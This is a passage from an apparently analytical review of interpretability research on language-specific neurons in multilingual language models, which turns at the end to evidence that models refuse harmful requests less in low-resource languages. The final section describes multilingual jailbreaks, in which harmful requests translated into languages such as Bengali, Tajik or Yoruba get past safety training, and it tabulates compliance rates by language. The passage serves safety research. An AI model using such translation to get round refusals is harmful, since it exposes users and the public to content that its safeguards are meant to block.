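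Another of their experiments fits the concept account better. They took the internal states for a fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch, and blended them in varying proportions. If each state is the sum of a part for the content and a part for the language, the blend is

$$\alpha h_{\text{nl}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{en}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

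and the answer should survive any choice of $\alpha$. It mostly did, with accuracy generally falling between the accuracies in the two languages, although the models leaned towards answering in English. This suggests that content and language can vary fairly independently inside the model.

### Shared features and the need for one internal language

The logit lens can only express an internal state as words. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) instead breaks the model's internal activity into features that stand for concepts and traces how they influence each other. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

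The researchers also replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym in the language of the question. This is stronger evidence than matching activity, because it shows that the model uses the shared features. English still had a special position, since the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages.

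Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, so sharing may increase with model size. However, the comparison covers only two models, and the ratio doesn't show how large the shared proportion is. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so it could miss language-specific processing alongside the shared features.

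If models depend on one internal language, disrupting it should make them less accurate. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this on LLM-jp-3, a Japanese model, and on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The researchers added long passages about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture to fill-in-the-blank questions, and used the logit lens to measure how stable the internal language was. In LLM-jp-3, accuracy usually fell as the internal language became less stable. In Gemma 3, there was often a strong correlation in the opposite direction, with accuracy rising as stability fell. The researchers conclude that good performance does not always require a consistent internal language.

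This evidence is weak because each correlation uses only five data points and some of the data barely vary. When Gemma 3 answered English questions with added English text, its instability score rounded to 0.02 at all five points, while its accuracy fell from 29% to 12%. Qwen2.5 got almost none of the Japanese questions right under any condition. The Gemma result shows that a stable internal language is not enough for good performance, but it can't show whether disrupting that language would be harmless.

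### Editing language neurons to improve a task

If a few neurons were responsible for a model's ability in a language, adjusting them should be an efficient way to improve its performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). They trained the models on a task in English and tested them in another language, the usual way to measure cross-lingual transfer. During the test, they replaced the outputs of the test language's neurons with fixed values, such as zero or each neuron's average on Wikipedia text in that language.

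The two tasks were XNLI and XQuAD. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it searches a passage for the answer to a question, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly. The table gives results for neurons selected with LAPE.

| Model and language | XNLI, unedited | Set to average | Set to zero | XQuAD, unedited | Set to average | Set to zero |
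|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | – | – | – | 56 | 10 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 39 | 42 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 38 | 35 | 22 |
| Mistral Nemo, Urdu | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.9 | – | – | – |
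| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | – | – | – | 47 | 24 | 14 |

Setting the neurons to their average raised scores by at most three points and sometimes lowered them sharply. The researchers also tried their own rule for selecting neurons, based on high activation in one language, with equally inconsistent results. Under that rule, setting the neurons to their average raised Llama's Chinese XQuAD score from 56 to 61 but cut Mistral Nemo's Vietnamese score from 39 to 11.

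Mondal and colleagues also claim that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity but does not significantly reduce task performance. This holds for XNLI, where no score fell by more than 1.6 points under either selection rule, and mostly holds for XQuAD with the neurons that their own rule selects. It is wrong for the LAPE neurons on XQuAD, where every score in the table fell by between 9 and 33 points. XNLI requires the model to understand Hindi but only to choose one of three labels, while XQuAD requires an exact piece of Hindi text. The LAPE neurons therefore seem to matter much less for judging what a sentence means than for handling its exact wording.

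Training the neurons didn't help either. After the researchers trained only the target language's neurons in Llama's feed-forward layers, XNLI accuracy was 80.1% in Vietnamese, 74.9% in Hindi and 69.8% in Urdu, slightly below the unedited scores in the table. Training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. But the researchers also trained the attention layers in every version, which may have left little for the neurons to add. All the training examples were also in English. Urdu neurons are mostly inactive on English text, almost by definition, so they would have received only a weak training signal. Zhao and colleagues, who did get gains from training selected units, used text in the target language.

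The results therefore count against the idea that editing these neurons is an easy way to carry a skill from English into another language. The perplexity test by Mondal and colleagues still supports the neurons' existence, since predictions became clearly worse when the researchers switched them off. The experiment is also a limited test for low-resource languages. The team chose these languages for their relatively low benchmark scores, but none of them is low-resource in the way that Tajik or Bashkir is.

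### Language information in every layer

In October, Martins and Dunn (2026) added new support for the argument that language information is spread out. Their paper, *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, gives the answer "Everywhere" in its subtitle. The researchers used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and represented each sentence at each layer by the average of its tokens' internal states.

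Their first experiment used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. For each language they computed a centroid, the average position of all its sentences. In layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% to 99% of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences were closest to the centroid of their own language. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, each sentence would be about equally far from all three centroids. The clusters overlapped somewhat more in layer 8 than in layer 16 but remained clearly separate.

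The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise 200 languages from the internal states of each layer. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. But much of this performance could come from the input text. Thai, the only language in the dataset that uses the Thai script, scored at least 0.99 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares a script with several others, scored about 0.76. A classifier can do well at layer 8 if traces of the input's letters and words remain there, whether or not the model uses them.

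A test with ambiguous strings avoids part of this problem. Martins and Dunn collected 70 strings that native speakers confirmed are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each string and measured how far the representation of the string alone moved. The string's tokens were identical every time, so any difference must come from the context. The strings moved towards the language of the added sentence, and generally moved further in the middle layers than in the first and last. Attention in the middle layers therefore seems to pass information about language from one sentence to the next, which would be hard to explain if those layers carried no information about language.

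Their claim that the model sees ambiguous strings as more Spanish than Portuguese is less convincing. They base it on a drift towards the Spanish centroid from layer 4 onwards and on the larger effect of Portuguese context. But in the layers for which the main text gives figures, most of the ambiguous strings were not nearest to the Spanish centroid. In layer 1, 85% were nearest to the Portuguese centroid, and in layer 8, 77% were. In layer 16, the last layer, 68% were nearest to the French centroid and 32% to the Spanish one. The measure is probably unreliable in that layer, because 97% of the strings with a Portuguese sentence in front were also nearest to the French centroid.

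Martins and Dunn state that they studied only one model and a small set of ambiguous strings. They also did not switch off any part of the model, so their results show that every layer contains language information, but not how much the model's output depends on that information in each layer.

### How information can be everywhere when the damage is local

The findings of Martins and Dunn are compatible with the concentration of language-specific neurons in the first and last layers of LLaMA-2, despite the apparent contradiction, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer subtracts it. Suppose a group of neurons in layer 2 adds a vector $d$ whenever the text is French. A classifier can then find $d$ at every later layer, even though the neurons in those layers may not use it. Switching off the group in layer 2 removes $d$ from all later layers,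 while switching off a neuron in layer 20 leaves it in place. Switching off neurons in the last layers would also do a lot of damage, because the model uses $d$ there to choose French words.

The same reasoning explains how the logit lens can show English at a layer where a classifier detects Portuguese. The lens shows only the part of the state that affects word scores, while a classifier can use the whole state. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle-layer states they studied contain information about the target language beyond the output words, like the third number in the invented example. So a middle layer can represent content in a form common to all languages and still encode which language is being processed.

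Ablation can also miss language-specific processing that is spread across many neurons. If 1,000 neurons in the middle layers each added a thousandth of $d$, switching off ten of them would do almost no damage, even though the 1,000 together carried all the information. A lack of damage is therefore poor evidence that the middle layers do no language-specific processing, and a high classifier score is equally poor evidence that they do.

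### The reply from the neuron view

Most of these results are compatible with the view that models rely on language-specific neurons. Tang et al. and Zhao et al. already propose that the middle layers process languages in a shared form. The neuron view requires only that converting each language into that form and back depends on neurons specific to that language.

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) supports the last of these stages. The researchers gave Qwen-3-32B multiple-choice questions in six languages. When they switched the instructions to English and left the questions in the original language, the share of answers in the right language fell from 45% to 8%, while the share of correct answers rose from 52% to 61%. Solving the problem and choosing the output language therefore seem to depend on partly separate processes. The model's internal states for English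 and non-English versions of a prompt became more alike in the early layers, stayed alike in the middle and diverged again near the end.

Tamo and colleagues then trained only the final layers of Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM, about 3% to 5% of the parameters. The share of answers in the right language rose from below 20% to above 98%, almost exactly as high as when the whole model was trained. They report no loss of accuracy, though BLOOM had little to lose, since it solved fewer than 1% of the maths problems before this training. As with steering, changing a small part of the model was enough to set its output language. But that part consisted of whole layers, so the result can't show that a few neurons within them control the output language.

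The evidence for an input stage is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that removing units from the first layers reduced reading comprehension much more in other languages than in English. But setting the Hindi LAPE neurons to zero lowered Llama 3.1's XNLI score by only 0.6 points, which suggests that early LAPE neurons are not essential for converting Hindi into a common form. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues also removed attention units, which LAPE does not count.

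The shared middle layers rule out the strongest version of the neuron view, in which French neurons do most of the processing whenever a model handles French. They leave open a weaker version, in which these neurons mainly convert French into and out of a common form. A refusal mechanism shared by all languages would most naturally sit between the two conversions. One way to test the weaker version would be to switch off a language's neurons in the first layers and then run a classifier like that of Martins and Dunn on the middle layers. If the classifier could no longer recognise the language, those neurons would be the source of the language information it finds everywhere. If it still could, the model would have other ways of encoding the language, and the neurons would matter less than the ablation results suggest.

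## How methods of finding language neurons handle many languages

The two preceding cases partly rest on different lists of neurons, so some of the disagreement may come from how researchers identify language neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) makes it possible to check this by comparing three methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same seven languages. The methods are LAPE, the entropy score of Tang and colleagues; a variant of LAPE from *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025); and the paper's own overlap method, which compares the whole range of a neuron's activation values in each language.

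The middle columns give the number of neurons that each method treats as specific to a language. The last column gives the share of a language's neurons that the overlap method also assigns to one or two other languages.

| Language | LAPE | Zhang and colleagues | Overlap method | Shared with other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 28 | 188 | 29% |
| Chinese | 715 | 107 | 27 | 93% |
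| French | 822 | 481 | 780 | 20% |
| Spanish | 619 | 318 | 616 | 26% |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 105 | 199 | 43% |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 540 | 915 | 8% |
| Japanese | 871 | 235 | 247 | 60% |
| Total | 4,587 | 1,814 | 2,972 | |

For Chinese, the largest count is 26 times the smallest. The methods also pick mostly different neurons. LAPE's list and the overlap method's list of single-language neurons share only 989 neurons, which is 22% of LAPE's list and 33% of the overlap method's.

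The researchers disabled the neurons in each part of the lists and measured the rise in average loss. A rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Disabling a language's share of the 989 neurons that both methods found raised the loss in that language by 0.27 nats on average. The rise was 0.30 nats for the 1,983 neurons that only the overlap method found, and 0.10 nats for the 3,598 that only LAPE found. Most of LAPE's neurons therefore seem to matter fairly little. However, the comparison probably overstates the disagreement between the methods, because it leaves out the neurons that the overlap method assigns to several languages, and LAPE may select some of those too.

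### Which languages are in the comparison

Whether a neuron counts as language-specific depends on which languages the study includes. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Spanish tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of six other languages. As in the earlier Chinese example, its LAPE score is 0.75, and it counts as a Spanish neuron. Now suppose it also fires on 60% of Portuguese tokens. Researchers would not detect this without testing Portuguese. If they added Portuguese as an eighth language, the same neuron would score 1.10 and count as a neuron for both languages.

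Testing only a few languages makes neurons look more specific than they are. In a study of only English and Chinese, a neuron that responds to any non-English text will look like a Chinese neuron. The result also depends on the model's training data. In two of the overlap study's models, English most often shares neurons with French and Spanish. In Qwen3-4B, which the researchers describe as heavily specialised in Chinese, English most often shares them with Chinese.

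### What counts as active

LAPE records how often a neuron's activation is above zero and ignores how far above or below it is. The overlap method keeps this information. It runs 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language through the model and draws up a histogram of each neuron's activation values in each language. For every pair of languages $k$ and $k'$, it then computes the overlap coefficient, the area that the two distributions $p^k$ and $p^{k'}$ have in common:

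$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\left(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\right)dv$$

The coefficient is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in the two languages and 0 if it never takes the same values in both.

Next, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between any two languages in different groups is as low as possible. With seven languages there are 63 possible splits. The method selects the neuron if that highest overlap is no greater than a threshold, which the researchers set at the 1st percentile of the model's overlap coefficients (about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B). It then assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group.

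In an invented example, a neuron's activation is spread evenly between 2 and 4 on Vietnamese text and between 0.5 and 2.5 on text in each of the other six languages. It fires on every token in every language, so LAPE gives it the maximum score and discards it. The Vietnamese distribution overlaps with each of the others only between 2 and 2.5, and each distribution has a height of 0.5, so the overlap coefficient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other six overlap completely with each other. Putting Vietnamese alone in one group therefore gives a highest overlap between the groups of 0.25, while any other split would separate two languages with an overlap of 1. Since 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.40, the overlap method selects the neuron as Vietnamese.

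This method also depends on the choice of languages. If a study adds an eighth language in which the same neuron's activation lies between 1.25 and 3.25, that language has an overlap of 0.625 with Vietnamese and with each of the other six. Every split now separates at least one pair with an overlap of 0.625 or more, so the neuron fails the test unless the threshold is much higher. A study with many closely related languages could therefore miss neurons that distinguish distant languages very well.

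In practice, the methods differ mostly on English. In Llama-3.1-8B, 70% of the English neurons that the overlap method finds have a negative average activation on English text. The Swish activation function never falls far below zero, so these neurons are nearly off in English. Across all the English neurons, the average activation is 0.05 on English text and 0.69 in the other languages. Many of them could just as well be called neurons for non-English text, since the method labels them English only because English is the smaller group.

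The negative English neurons affect the output. When the researchers steered the model from English into another language, patching these neurons gave the right language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons. When they steered it from another language into English, LAPE's neurons did better, at 97% against 71%. Kojima and colleagues had already found that low-output neurons could be essential for choosing the output language, and this result helps to explain why.

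It also strengthens the suspicion that LAPE finds few English neurons because of how it scores them. A model that works largely in English could treat other languages as exceptions and have neurons that activate when the text is in another language.

LAPE has a further problem in gated models because it uses the gate's value, while the neuron passes on the gate multiplied by a second sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is positive about 25% of the time, and the rate varies between languages. The product is positive about 50% of the time in every language, so counting its positive values barely distinguishes one language from another. Selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate reduced LAPE's selectivity (the damage to the target language divided by the average damage to the others) from 22.8 to 4.5, and the overlap method's from 273.7 to 193.9. LAPE therefore works partly because it uses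 the gate instead of the product.

### Who owns a shared neuron

Zhang and colleagues noticed that many neurons fire often in several languages but not in all of them. They sort neurons into three types by counting the languages in which the firing probability exceeds a threshold. A language-specific neuron exceeds it in one language, a language-related neuron in at least two but not all, and a general neuron in every language. They also change the LAPE score so that it favours active neurons:

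$$\text{score} = \text{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the firing probability in language $k$. The procedure sets $\lambda$ automatically, giving 0.341 for Llama-3.1-8B. With this value, a LAPE score of 0.75 falls to 0.55 for a neuron that fires on 60% of Chinese tokens, but stays at 0.75 for one that fires on 0.6%.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten languages on two models fine-tuned for mathematics. They chose the neurons using answers to maths problems instead of Wikipedia articles. Switching off a language's specific neurons together with its related ones, which it shares with other languages, reduced accuracy in that language more than switching off the specific ones alone, so the shared neurons contribute. Accuracy in the other languages fell only a little. Zhang and colleagues explain that the related neurons are spread fairly evenly over many other languages, so no single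 language depends on many of them. However, their measure of accuracy requires a correct number in the correct language, so a correct answer given in English to a question in another language would be counted as wrong.

General neurons dominated the middle of the model. Specific neurons were again concentrated near both ends, but their number fell again in the very last layers.

The results for Chinese depend heavily on how shared neurons are treated. The overlap method associates 403 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with Chinese, and 376 of them (93.3%) are also associated with at least one other language. Of these, 232 are shared only with Japanese, and another 78 with both Japanese and Vietnamese. Patching the 27 neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia by a negligible 0.01 nats. Patching the 232 shared only with Japanese raised it by 1.24 nats, which multiplies perplexity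 by about 3.5, and raised the Japanese loss by 0.92 nats.

A researcher who looked only at single-language neurons could conclude that Chinese has hardly any, and one who left Japanese out of the study would have counted those 232 neurons as Chinese. Japanese, by contrast, has 247 neurons of its own, which is consistent with the fact that it also uses two scripts that Chinese does not.

Other pairs of languages share far fewer neurons, though the estimates vary with the method. Zhang and colleagues' rule finds 268 neurons shared by Indonesian and Vietnamese, while the overlap method finds 26. Across the four most common groups, the totals are 1,329 and 465. On Wikipedia text, disabling the overlap method's neurons does almost seven times as much damage per neuron. Zhang and colleagues' looser rule probably includes many neurons that are active in both languages but don't matter much to either.

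### Zero or an average

The overlap study reports that disabling the neurons it finds damages the target language up to 4.9 times as much per neuron as disabling LAPE's. This figure comes from mean-patching, which in this study replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. The researchers also repeated the test with activations set to zero. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for the language whose neurons they disabled.

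| Language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, average | Overlap, zero | Overlap, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Chinese | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| French | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Indonesian | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 1.72 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

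When the neurons are set to zero, the advantage per neuron falls from 4.9 times to about 2.4 times. Disabling the overlap method's neurons then does slightly less total damage than disabling LAPE's, though there are about a third fewer of them. Much of the headline result therefore comes from how the researchers disabled the neurons.

They have good reason to prefer averages to zeros. English neurons are already close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. The invented Vietnamese neuron is not zero in any language, so zeroing it could disturb all seven. Replacing its activation with 1.5, its average in the other languages, removes only what is specific to Vietnamese.

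The damage from using averages depends on which neurons are moved. Averages move neurons further, which could make damage too easy to produce, so the researchers also moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.20 for the selected neurons, and harmed all languages equally.

It is less clear that the damage measures how much the model needs these neurons. Setting an English neuron to its average value on non-English text removes information, but it also signals that the text is probably not English. If the model uses that signal, it will predict English words badly even if it could have managed without the neuron. The steering results suggest that this happens, since the same kind of edit makes the model change language. Replacing the neurons' values with zeros probably understates their importance,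 and replacing them with averages may overstate it.

Patching affected task scores less than perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching a language's neurons lowered reading comprehension in that language by 4.9 percentage points with the overlap method and 2.8 with LAPE. The model normally scores 47% on this four-way multiple-choice test, so it kept almost four-fifths of its margin over guessing even though its perplexity had more than tripled. Scores on maths problems fell by 9.4 and 7.0 points respectively. Other languages were almost unaffected. This fits Mondal and colleagues' finding that switching off language neurons hardly affects judgements about what a sentence means.

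### Choosing neurons by importance

Like Zhao and colleagues' earlier work, *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) selects neurons by importance rather than activity. It defines language specificity by functional necessity, so a set of neurons is specific to Vietnamese if disabling it harms the model's performance in Vietnamese more than in other languages.

To find candidates, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the model's output backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant. This gives each neuron a relevance score for each text. They then select neurons whose scores in one language have high kurtosis, which means that a few texts have extreme scores, and set those neurons to zero.

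Kurtosis is an odd way to judge whether a neuron is necessary. A neuron that contributed steadily to every Vietnamese sentence would have low kurtosis, so the method could miss the kind of neuron its own definition describes.

In LLaMA-2-7B, disabling the Vietnamese set of neurons cut Vietnamese reading comprehension accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Disabling LAPE's neurons lowered no score by more than 1.2 points. But the Vietnamese set was far from exclusive to Vietnamese, since disabling it also lowered the model's score on an English exam by 10.6 points.

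The Chinese results show why such studies need a good control. Disabling the neurons selected for Chinese lowered the Chinese exam score by 1.6 points, the English score by 2.1 and the Vietnamese score by 3.8. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3.1 points. Le and Li use a single score that is higher when disabling neurons damages the target language and spares the others. For Chinese, random neurons get 0.153 and the selected neurons get 0.078. Their claim that the method consistently beats random selection is therefore wrong for Chinese, one of the three languages tested.

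Their most useful result for safety may come from the chat version of the model, where they disabled the same Vietnamese neurons without searching for them again. Vietnamese scores fell by 12 points, while English scores fell by only 2.9. The overlap study's method also worked on Aya-23-8B, an instruction-tuned model. Language neurons can evidently survive a model's training as an assistant, although neither study counted refusals.

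*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem differently, by looking for language-specific sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. These features are learned directions of the kind *LangFIR* uses for steering. If a model represents French by a combination of 50 neurons that also do other things, one feature could in principle capture the combination. But researchers must also make choices, such as how many directions to learn and what text to learn them from. An autoencoder trained on very little Swahili might have no Swahili feature even if the model represents Swahili clearly.

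### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (August 2026) tested how far such findings survive a change of method. Their language experiment covered 17 open models with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. They used 44 matched sentences in English and Chinese, 32 for choosing neurons and 12 for testing. Their main method ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much a change in the neuron would affect the loss. They then set the highest-ranked neurons for each language to zero.

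Disabling Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Disabling English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, and in Llama-3.1-70B it hurt Chinese more, by 4.2 nats.

The researchers then ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly they fired in one language than in the other. The Chinese and English results now each held in seven of the nine models, so the apparent difference between the two languages came partly from the method. Wu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only the weakest claim, that some language-specific structure can be localised in most models.

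This is a fair reading of their experiment, though 12 test sentences per language are very few. The weak English results may also be partly due to the use of zeros, which made English neurons look useless in the overlap study. Wu and colleagues suggest trying averages next. Zeros are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because English showed an effect in seven of nine models under the second ranking.

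Their Chinese result is stronger than their cautious conclusion suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the Chinese neurons raised the Chinese loss by 9.8 nats more than the English loss. Zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons in the same model raised the Chinese loss by only 0.28 nats. Ranking neurons by importance apparently finds a small set whose removal severely damages the model's Chinese but has little effect on its English. Because the experiment tested only two languages, it can't show whether these neurons are specific to Chinese or also used for Japanese.

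The choice of method therefore determines which neurons are identified as language-specific, how many there are, and whether English seems to have any. The number of "French neurons" a study reports, for example, depends more on its selection rule than on French itself. The evidence that such neurons exist depends much less on the method, because very different searches find small sets whose removal harms one language, or a closely related pair, far more than the rest. This supports the weaker version of the neuron view.

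### Language, culture and topic

A neuron that fires mainly on Persian text may be responding to something other than the language, such as the subject matter. Persian and Danish Wikipedia cover different subjects, so a neuron for Iranian history would fire more often on Persian articles than on Danish ones.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate language from culture in four models. They found language neurons with LAPE and Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They then found culture neurons by applying the same entropy score to texts chosen to represent the corresponding cultures, including proverbs, poetry, social norms and answers to surveys about values. After they removed the neurons that LAPE had assigned to each culture's language, an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons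 remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing these remaining neurons raised perplexity on the culture texts by about 76% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons did.

They conclude that much of a model's cultural information is separable from language. The experiment is suggestive, but each culture was paired with only one language, and the culture texts also include dialects, slang and different levels of formality. A neuron for colloquial Danish might fire often on those texts and seldom on Wikipedia, and it would then count as a pure culture neuron. One could test for this with English texts about Denmark and Danish texts about Iran. A neuron for Danish culture should fire mainly on the English texts, and a neuron for the Danish language mainly on the Danish ones.

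Topic is easier to rule out as an explanation for the damage in the ablation tests. The overlap study chose its neurons with Wikipedia text but also tested them on FLORES+, a set of sentences translated into many languages. Patching raised the loss in the target language by an average of 1.69 nats on FLORES+, compared with 1.20 on Wikipedia. Because the FLORES+ sentences have the same content in every language, topic can't explain why patching harmed one language and not the others. Wu and colleagues' matched sentences also control for topic. Some language neurons may still respond to culture or topic, but they evidently respond to language too.

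### Low-resource languages

These neuron studies provide little evidence about low-resource languages. The overlap study uses the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues. Le and Li use English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and Wu and colleagues use only English and Chinese. Namazifard and Galke describe Danish and Persian as lower-resource, which is reasonable compared with English but not with Tajik. Zhang and colleagues come closest to studying low-resource languages, with Swahili, Thai and Bengali.

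Some methods can exclude a language because they need too much text. Joshi and colleagues mention a national language with 5,500 Wikipedia articles. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language, which would require about 18,000 tokens from each of those articles. The overlap method's 100,000 tokens would require only about 18 per article, so researchers could apply it to far more languages than its creators tried.

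SmolLM3-3B, which doesn't officially support Vietnamese or Indonesian, provides some indirect evidence about languages that a model knows badly. The overlap method finds only a small group of neurons that the two languages share, but patching this group significantly harmed the model's performance in both. The researchers suggest that an unsupported language may rely heavily on a few neurons. Activating the neurons to steer the model from English produced Vietnamese only 41% of the time and Indonesian 13%, compared with 95% and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers attribute this to unstable signals in the model. Lack of official support can't be the full reason, because SmolLM3 doesn't officially support Chinese or Japanese either, and steering into those languages worked about 85% of the time.

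For a language such as Tajik, there are at least three possibilities. A model might have a few neurons for it, as SmolLM3 seems to have for Vietnamese. It might process Tajik mainly with neurons it learned for Russian, which uses almost the same alphabet, or for Persian, which is closely related. Or it might have been trained on so little Tajik that no consistent group of neurons responds to it. A study could begin to distinguish these by applying the overlap method to Tajik, Russian and Persian together, patching each group of neurons it found, and checking in which languages the model performed worse.

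## The case that low-resource languages get weaker refusals

The neuron studies mostly leave out languages such as Tajik, but some tests of refusal include them. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92.0% in Tajik. Gaps of this size are the best evidence that low-resource languages get weaker refusals. Researchers have measured such gaps in four open models for Yoruba, and in one of those models for Bashkir and Tajik. Evidence also supports the broader claim that models become steadily less safe as a language's resources shrink, but there are clear exceptions.

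### Early tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes ordinary users from people who deliberately misuse a model. In its "unintentional" scenario, a Bengali speaker asks a question in Bengali and gets a harmful answer the model would have refused to give in English. In the "intentional" scenario, someone combines the language with an instruction meant to defeat the model's safety training. A gap between languages in the unintentional scenario would mean that speakers of some languages get less protection even when nobody is trying to exploit the gap.

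For their dataset, MultiJail, native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers sent the requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4, translated the answers into English with Google Translate, and used GPT-4 to judge them. In a pilot study, GPT-4's judgments had agreed closely with human ones. The researchers grouped languages by their share of CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and low-resource ones less than 0.1%. The table gives harmful-response rates in the unintentional scenario.

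| Model | English | High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. That matches the averages, but much of ChatGPT's low-resource average comes from Bengali, where its rate of harmful content was 28.3%. Swahili and Javanese must therefore have averaged only 8.3%, below the medium-resource group. GPT-4 fits the trend better, with a rate of 12.7% in Bengali and an average in the other two of 8.9%, which is still about twice its medium-resource rate.

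GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the three low-resource languages for 22.9% of the requests. This figure would have been a little above the average of 10.2% per language if GPT-4 had failed on mostly the same requests in all three, and 30.5% if it had failed on completely different ones. GPT-4's safety training therefore still had an effect in these languages, but the requests that got past it varied considerably by language.

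Language mattered less in the intentional scenario. The harmful-response rate in English was already 72.1% for ChatGPT and 28.3% for GPT-4, and the averages for the other nine languages were 80.9% and 40.7%. Resource level made little difference. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the malicious instruction has the strongest influence on the model's response.

Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that harmful requests translated into low-resource languages bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

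### Compliance rates by language

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most useful figures for individual languages. Before their experiments on refusal directions, they tested three open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. They translated the requests with Google Translate, translated the answers back into English, and counted refusals with WildGuard, an automatic classifier. The compliance rates in the table include irrelevant and garbled answers as well as harmful ones.

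| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
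| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

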